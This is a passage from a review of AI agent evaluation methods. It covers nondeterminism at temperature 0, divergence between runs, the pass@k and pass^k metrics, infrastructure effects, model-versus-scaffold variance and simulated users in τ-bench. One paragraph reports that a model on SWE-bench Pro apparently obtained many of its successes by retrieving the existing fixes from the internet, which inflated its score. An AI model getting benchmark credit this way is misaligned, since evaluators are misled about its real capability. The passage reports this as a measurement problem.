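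A rounding difference only matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the preprint version of a study of numerical nondeterminism, shows such a case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have".

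Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to parallel threads that finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the operations that models normally use to generate text don't depend on which thread finishes first, and identical batches give identical results. The dispute makes little difference to an evaluator who uses a model over the internet, since they control neither the threads nor the other users.

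Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Hardware and batch size can have a large effect on scores on a small benchmark. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, which has only 30 mathematics problems, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 settings, about the same as if a fair coin toss had decided whether each answer was correct. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Both figures are for a common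 16-bit number format. Using 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation but took about twice as much memory and time.

Another remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same idea into SGLang, a program for running language models. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can therefore get repeatable outputs if they accept the slowdown.

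Repeatable outputs are useful for finding bugs, but they don't make a score more accurate. None of the 12 settings in the AIME'24 experiment is the correct one. An evaluator who fixes one of them gets the same score each time without seeing that the other 11 would have given different scores. Random sampling over several runs shows the spread, and averaging the scores removes much of it. Yuan and colleagues recommend this approach when resources allow.

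### From one token to a failed task

An agent's runs can diverge just as live conversations do. A different token can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call changes what the agent reads next.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and recorded the position of the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32, respectively. These positions are all within about the first 1% of a trajectory's tokens.

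In one example, the task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over an object called a paginator. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory and looked at more of the code. The first run then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, while the second put it in the right place and passed the tests.

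This illustrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome, because either run's result could have changed at many later points. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each version of the sentence and comparing the success rates.

The two Django runs used the same search tool with different arguments, and this may be a common pattern. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on 19 office-type tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, repeated runs tended to call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments.

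Early mistakes can also persist for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to mark where each error entered in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents make an early mistake and recover.

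### Solved once or solved every time

Two runs almost always differ in wording, but most tasks still have the same outcome each time. Two metrics describe the variation in outcomes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Researchers have used pass@k for code generation since 2021. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao and others introduced in 2024. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench results for retail tasks, where GPT-4o had a 61% chance of succeeding in one attempt but only about a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts.

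Suppose an evaluator runs a task $n$ times and $s$ of those runs succeed. The estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs of a task, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and only 6 of them contain nothing but successes. The task's pass^5 is therefore 6/252, or 2.4%. Only four runs failed, so every choice of five includes at least one success, and the task's pass@5 is 100%.

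| $k$ | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.4% |

Calculating pass^5 as $0.6^5$, which is 7.8%, would overestimate it on average. This is because 0.6 is itself an estimate, and taking the fifth power raises the result more when that estimate is too high than it lowers it when the estimate is too low. The formula with binomial coefficients is right on average if the runs are independent. It can still be far off for a single task, but it becomes useful when an evaluator averages it over many tasks.

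DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. This means that in a typical set of five attempts, it failed 47% of the tasks every time, solved about 16% every time and had mixed results on the other 37%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent. It had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results were mixed on 27% of the tasks.

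The choice of metric depends on how the agent is used. Pass@5 suits a programmer whose tests can pick out a correct solution among five. Pass^5 matters more to a company whose agent issues refunds, because the agent gets only one attempt at each refund.

The figures for DeepSWE-preview also show how unequal the tasks are. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. In reality it solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never, which keeps the total score fairly steady. If a benchmark has $N$ tasks, task $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of success and the tasks are independent within a run, the variance of the score of one run is

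$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The within-task variance, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is largest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the task half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to about half that variance.

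*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could contribute to the observed variation. The standard deviation of a four-run average was 1.01 points when estimated from the variation within each task, and 1.75 points when estimated with a formula that assumes the same chance of success on every task.

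Buran and Čadek, by contrast, often found more variation than predicted by a model that treats each task as an independent coin flip. Conditions that affect a whole run could be one reason. For example, a slow server could make many tasks fail together, which would increase the variance.

### Do longer tasks vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues write that longer trajectories vary more because small differences have more time to grow. They infer this from trajectories diverging early, and did not compare tasks of different lengths.

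The inference is doubtful for pass/fail tasks, where the within-task variance depends only on the probability of success. Suppose, as in the earlier ten-turn example, that an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and can't repair a mistake. It then succeeds at a one-step task 95% of the time, and its result (0 or 100) has a standard deviation of 22 points. At 13 steps the success rate is about 51% and the standard deviation is 50 points. At 50 steps the success rate is 8%, and the standard deviation falls back to 27 points because the agent usually fails. Longer tasks should therefore make results vary more for an agent that usually succeeds, and less for one that already fails most of the time.

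Khanal and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They built 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The researchers also calculated a "variance amplification factor", which is the variance of the results on the two longer groups divided by the variance on the two shorter groups.

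The last column of the next table gives the ratio one would expect from the success rates alone, which is $p(1-p)$ for the longer tasks divided by $p(1-p)$ for the shorter ones.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks (%) | Success on longer tasks (%) | Amplification factor | Expected from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 83.2 | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7 | 72.7 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
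| Qwen3 32B | 72.7 | 48.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1 | 44.6 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8 | 13.8 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The success rates explain the factor almost entirely. Khanal and colleagues treat a high factor as a sign of capability and advise users to prefer models that have both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks. That advice seems mistaken, since a model that solved every long task would have a factor of zero. The factor is also calculated from the variance across tasks, which mixes differences in difficulty with chance variation between runs, so it can't show whether repeated attempts at the same long task vary more than repeated attempts at a short one.

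The time a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to how many tool calls an agent will make. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while an equally long coding task needs 15 to 25. As task duration increased, the average share of subtasks completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) makes a smaller comparison by difficulty, using three runs of one agent on business planning problems. The largest standard deviation was 6.5 points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the share of workable solutions stayed low and had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. This fits the calculation above, but three runs are very few, and the researchers picked one of them because it resembled their main result.

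The calculation also assumes that the risk of failure stays the same from step to step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines this with tens of thousands of runs published by METR, an independent evaluator, and finds no evidence that the risk declines as a task goes on. However, the analysis has to assume that long tasks begin like shorter ones, which did not hold in the study's own controlled experiment. It is still unknown whether task length adds variance beyond its effect on the success rate. Finding out would require running each task many times and comparing long and short tasks with equal success rates.

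### Memory, networks and changing websites

An agent can also get a different result because the environment behaved differently. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its own computing cluster. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded that amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

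Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't clearly change, as most of the runs that avoided an error would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Most of that gain therefore came from agents succeeding with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

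A memory limit is the same in every run, so repeating the test doesn't show its effect. Other conditions change slowly. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they haven't measured this. Ten runs on one afternoon would all share the same conditions, so Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days.

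Network services can fail outright, and these failures may be recorded as the agent's. In a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in 26 of one system's 58 runs. The scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three models used up their daily quota of free requests after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%.

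The operating system can influence an agent's choices too. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes giving the same prompts to four models on Windows and Linux. Several of them chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Another test was supposed to show whether agents prefer Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the user account was called "azureuser" and the name appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell why. The article gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unknown. It also says that coding agents and their extensions update themselves, which can change a score within days without anyone noticing.

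Tests on live websites can also give different scores because the pages change. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hosting its own copies of 23 real business applications, fixing the software versions and restoring the original data before every task. *ContractBench* (2026) goes further, with a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature 0. Across 25 models, 86.6% of its 733 model-task combinations had the same result in all three runs, and most of the rest involved a few tasks that depend on timing. *ContractBench* had no uncontrolled version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that stability came from the controls.

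Internet access can affect the score far more than any of this. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's later history and restricted the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

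### Has consistency improved along with average scores?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that can browse the web and handle files, and 26 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

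The overall reliability score, which combines an agent's consistency, resistance to disturbances and ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly over the two years. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Between runs, agents also varied the order of their actions more than the kinds of action they took.

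The paper defines outcome consistency as the average over tasks of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts end the same way, but only 0.36 if four succeed and one fails. The expression equals $1-4\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so it falls as the within-task variance rises, and it depends on average performance. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts can't score below 0.81, because it fails almost every time, while one that succeeds on half can score almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Improving from 5% to 50% can therefore reduce consistency even though users are better off.

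This gives a simpler explanation for two findings. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. But small models may fail the same tasks every time. And as GAIA's tasks got harder, consistency usually either rose or fell steadily, depending on the model. That would happen if weak models went from sometimes succeeding to always failing, which raises consistency, while strong models went from always succeeding to sometimes succeeding, which lowers it. The low consistency of models with high average scores is harder to explain this way, because their consistency could in principle be close to 1.

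The models ran at temperature 0 where possible, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran at their default settings. Newer models are more often reasoning models, so the comparison over time might hide some improvement. The SWE-bench experiment suggests that the difference in temperature matters little, since temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation there.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of data-analysis tasks, compared with 78 to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and the older GPT-4o. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, 2 in four runs and 6 in none. By the formula above, its outcome consistency is 0.97, while a model with the same average score could have had a consistency as low as 0.55.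 This is strong evidence that a current model can be almost perfectly repeatable on some tasks.

Recent agents still vary a lot from run to run on harder benchmarks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of everyday tasks that people might delegate to an agent, reports an average success rate of 49.2% across its models and scaffolds. The agents solved 65.6% of tasks at least once in three runs and 32.9% in all three, so two runs of the same agent had different outcomes on about 22% of tasks on average.

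## How much of an agent's score comes from the software around the model?

When models range widely in ability, the model accounts for most of the difference between agents' scores. Among closely matched models, the scaffold can matter more, and a scaffold that suits a model badly can halve its score. In the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, switching the scaffold from nano-agent to R2E-Gym at the models' usual temperatures raised Qwen3-32B's average score by 7.5 points but lowered Devstral-2's by 28.6. Each average covers ten runs with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points, so chance can't explain either change.

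### What a scaffold decides

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as three procedures that run in a loop around a model. One pass through the loop looks like this:

$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{select}}\; c_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{model}}\; a_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{execute}}\; s_{t+1}.$$

The state $s_t$ includes the history so far, the files and the remaining budget. The first procedure selects the model's input $c_t$, which can include instructions, tool descriptions and part of the history. The model then chooses an action $a_t$. The second procedure executes the action and adds the result to the state, and it may retry a failed call or summarise old messages. The third procedure, a stopping rule, determines whether to repeat these steps. The model receives only $c_t$, so it can't use a fact that the scaffold has dropped from the history.

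Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose features they could switch off one at a time to measure the effect of each. They ran two open models in it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on 107 medical tasks, some of which take place in a web browser, such as resolving a rejected insurance claim. Without summaries of old messages, the history outgrew the space available in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Without the planning feature, which shows the model an up-to-date plan at every step, GPT-OSS gave up much sooner and its success rate on browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero, while Qwen's didn't change.

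A feature can also work poorly with the way a model usually calls tools. Some scaffolds save space by hiding tools until the model searches for them, and then require a special command to use them. Both models tended to find a tool and call it directly by name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs on clinical calculations, where Qwen used three times as many tokens for the same score. With this feature, GPT-OSS scored lower on all four kinds of task.

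Training is another reason a scaffold can suit one model better than another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Thangarajah and others in which models trained on trajectories from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in a different one. The scores of models without that training varied far less between scaffolds.

In the extreme case, the scaffold does the task instead of the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable data service. With the original scaffold, which retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, seven models of very different ability produced identical submissions. When the models had to handle those steps themselves on a task with duplicate records, four got everything right, GPT-4o succeeded in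 some runs, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

### The largest reported gaps

Some of the most quoted scaffold effects come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models through the same benchmarks. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page covers 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents attempted them with either SWE-Agent, a scaffold for editing code, or HAL's generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools for every benchmark.

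| Model | SWE-Agent (%) | Generalist (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46 | 12 | 34 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54 | 6 | 48 |

The Sonnet 4.5 figures appear only on the leaderboard. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), covers nine other models. It supports the general pattern, since the specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on these tasks and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers.

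Nearly all the leaderboard scores come from one run, and with 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 7 points. Opus 4.1 ran twice in SWE-Agent, and its two scores were 14 points apart. Sonnet 4.5 still clearly did worse in the generalist scaffold, because its 34-point gap is more than three standard errors. The results also give fair evidence that the scaffold's effect depends on the model, since o4-mini lost 29 points more than Opus 4.1, which is slightly more than two standard errors.

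Some of these gaps may come from faulty connections between model and scaffold. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in one scaffold and 0% in the other, which looks more like a compatibility problem than a lack of ability. Kapoor and colleagues report that scaffolds can fail without an error message, and that a change to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds for o3 and o4-mini. They fixed the faults they found, but others may remain.

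HAL also found that the best scaffold depended on the model even when both scaffolds were built for website tasks. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, which tests such tasks, Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

### How much belongs to the model?

Gaps like these suggest that the scaffold matters as much as the model, but several larger analyses give the model most of the credit. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. If $p$ is the probability that an agent solves a task, then

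$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + \text{pairing} - \text{difficulty}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the agent has a 50% chance. The pairing term is the part of an agent's ability that the separate effects of its model and scaffold don't explain. It includes the interaction between the two, chance variation, and unrecorded differences such as a newer version of the scaffold.

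Bulut estimated that on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold (the software around the model) for 38%, and the specific pairing of the two for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold have only ever run together, a high score could be due to either, and the estimated split depends largely on the statistical method's assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. The model's share rose to 81% (interval 54 to 93%), while the scaffold's fell to 14% (2 to 39%) and the pairing's to 5% (2 to 14%). These estimates are still imprecise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds overlap more, the shares were 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for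 the pairing, with narrower intervals.

The scaffold can have a large effect even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. In the 35 SWE-bench runs, the scaffold's variance was 0.85 on the log-odds scale, which is a standard deviation of 0.92. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise that chance to about 72%, compared with about 91% for a model one standard deviation better.

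Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached a similar conclusion with new runs. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in two scaffolds, the shared Terminus-2 and the one made by the model's developer, with three runs of each combination. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models were 45.1 points apart on a 100-point scale, 5.2 times the 8.7 points between the best and worst scaffolds. But each developer's scaffold ran only that developer's models, so the analysis can't separate how good a scaffold is in general from how well it fits those models.

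MedicalHarness avoids this problem because it ran each of its five models three times in each of its five scaffolds, so the interaction between model and scaffold can be separated from chance. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

The scaffold had a much larger effect in other experiments. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench tasks in three scaffolds. The simplest had no retries, checks or compression of the history, and the other two added such features. The average score rose from 53% with the simplest scaffold to 63% with the fullest. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

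The next table puts these results in the same terms. The last row is calculated from the published scores, and Bulut's rows use the log-odds scale. In rows with a dash, the other shares include chance variation.

| Data | Models | Scaffolds | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Pairing (%) | Repeated runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench, all runs | 111 | 65 | 53 | 38 | 9 | – |
| Bulut, SWE-bench, overlapping runs | 10 | 10 | 81 | 14 | 5 | – |
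| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 | 45 | 88 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 5 | 5 | 58 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, SWE-bench | 3 | 3 | 3 | 87.5 | 9.5 | – |

### Why the shares differ

Estimates of the scaffold's share of the variance differ mostly because studies choose different models. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 5 points between scaffolds, and ignore interaction and chance. If the standard deviation between models is 15 points, the scaffold's share is $25/(225+25)$, or 10%. If it is 2 points, the scaffold's share is $25/(4+25)$, or 86%. The choice of scaffold is equally important to the user in both cases, because scores vary between scaffolds by the same amount.

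Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide gap between models was inevitable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. If the runs in this second study varied as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, after allowing for its smaller number of tasks, three equally good models would show a variance of nearly 4 by chance, which is more than the 2.4 measured. The ratio of 7.8 therefore reflects a clear effect of the scaffold and no clear difference between the models. The six ranking reversals that Zhang, Xu and colleagues count, out of nine possible, could also be due to chance, because the models were never more than 5 points apart in any scaffold.

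The medical tests show that the choice of models can change the result within a single study. On questions about long patient records, the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models when all five models were included, but 1.45 times when only the three models in the paper's main results were included.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, fits the same pattern. It reports that moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), while replacing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5 or 6 points. But one of the replacements was HY4 Flash, a smaller version of the same model, and a large enough gap between models would have reversed the comparison.

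The quality of the scaffolds also matters. HAL's generalist and the simplest scaffold of Zhang, Xu and colleagues lack features that finished coding products have. Liu and Han compared three widely used scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and found smaller differences. They ran seven models on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks and four of those models on 445 others. They also reran unchanged agents, which most scaffold studies don't do. On the larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. On the hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged agent.

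The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks.

A good scaffold can score poorly if it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a comparison by Zheng and others in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have blamed the scaffold's design.

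The scaffold's effect on particular tasks can also be much larger than its average effect. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrank to about 2 points on the other 445 tasks. In the medical tests, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance on long patient records, compared with 24% on average. The scaffolds often differed in whether the agent delivered an answer. On record questions and clinical calculations, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the agent answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One scaffold, ZeroClaw, hit the one-hour limit in 50 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs.

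Public leaderboard scores are also hard to compare because teams choose models and scaffolds together and may put more work into the pairings they plan to sell. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports gaps of up to 29.8 points between scaffolds running the same model on SWE-bench Verified, but these submissions can also differ in age, number of attempts and effort. Bulut found two runs whose detailed results contradicted their reported scores, and including these faulty records would have made the pairing variance more than five times as large.

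Very small experiments can't show how much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Changing the one setting that selects the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking. Each combination ran once on 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The researchers say chance variation was about as large as the differences between scaffolds, and none of their significance tests found a clear effect.

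### One common scaffold, or the best one for each model?

Bulut recommends running every new model in the same simple reference scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, and Epoch AI has made a similar suggestion. Using a shared scaffold makes comparisons between models fairer, because any advantage or handicap that affects them all equally cancels out of the difference between their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) relies on this cancellation when it estimates how dependable model rankings on public leaderboards are.

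Evidence suggests that such rankings carry over to other scaffolds. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimated the ability of models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from their results in all scaffolds, and found a correlation of 0.974 with their ability in Terminus-2. Those estimates included the Terminus-2 runs, which raises the correlation. Bulut removed these runs and still found a correlation of 0.95 across 25 models. High correlations are easier to get when models range widely in ability, so this result is weak evidence that two models with similar scores would keep their order in another scaffold.

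Comparing models in the same scaffold doesn't remove the interaction between model and scaffold, which can change the size of a lead even if the order stays the same. In Liu and Han's larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat Qwen3.8-27B by about 5 points in Claude Code and by 13 or 14 in OpenCode. No scaffold is neutral between models. Terminus-2 has the model plan, execute and finish in a fixed sequence, while Codex and Claude Code let it keep checking and correcting its work. Shi and colleagues observed that GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Testing every model in the same scaffold can therefore underestimate what a model can do in the product its developer sells.

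The alternative is to test each model in the scaffold that suits it best. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It ran most Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and the rest in mini-SWE-agent, and it lists the scaffold beside every score. A buyer can see how well each combination performs, but the scores don't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2% in Claude Code and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% in mini-SWE-agent, and the six-point difference could come from the model, the scaffold or both.

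Testing each model at its best also rewards developers who put more work into their scaffold. And if evaluators try several scaffolds and report the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good for a model, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points each. The highest of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

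Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept comparisons that run every model in the same scaffold, provided that evaluators disclose the scaffold in detail. They also accept running at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, which shows how the scaffold's effect varies between models. They answer the objection that separating model and scaffold is artificial by saying that a score for the whole product can't be used to rank models.

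They also doubt that better models will make scaffolds unimportant, because developers have redesigned scaffolds as models improved instead of removing them. Claude Opus 5.5's results are weak evidence that scaffolds may matter less for better models, since its scores differed by only 2 points across Liu and Han's three scaffolds on 391 of the easier tasks. However, it solved at least 93% of those tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference.

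A full grid quickly becomes expensive. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 running each model with two scaffolds. Their design is a reasonable compromise, because the common scaffold allows a direct comparison and the second run shows how much each model gains from its developer's own software. The design still needs enough tasks to measure that gain. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five.

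## Does it matter who plays the user?

An agent's score on a conversational test can change by 15 points when a different language model plays the user. In the largest comparison, the agent scored higher with most simulated users than with people. It is much less clear whether testing with simulated users also ranks agents in the wrong order, because few studies have tested several agents with people.

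### How a τ-bench task works

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent under test plays the company's representative. The agent can't see the customer's instructions. In one retail task from Yao and colleagues, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

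The agent has a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. The agent must identify her, look up the order, work out both savings, explain the restriction and carry out the return. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it writes a special marker to end the conversation. A program then calculates the reward:

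$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct result, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may not be enough for real success, because the agent could break the policy by processing the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

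This check works only if the customer's instructions lead to a single correct result. The developers therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The customer's behaviour can still determine the reward. In one trial, the agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer accepted it without checking its features.

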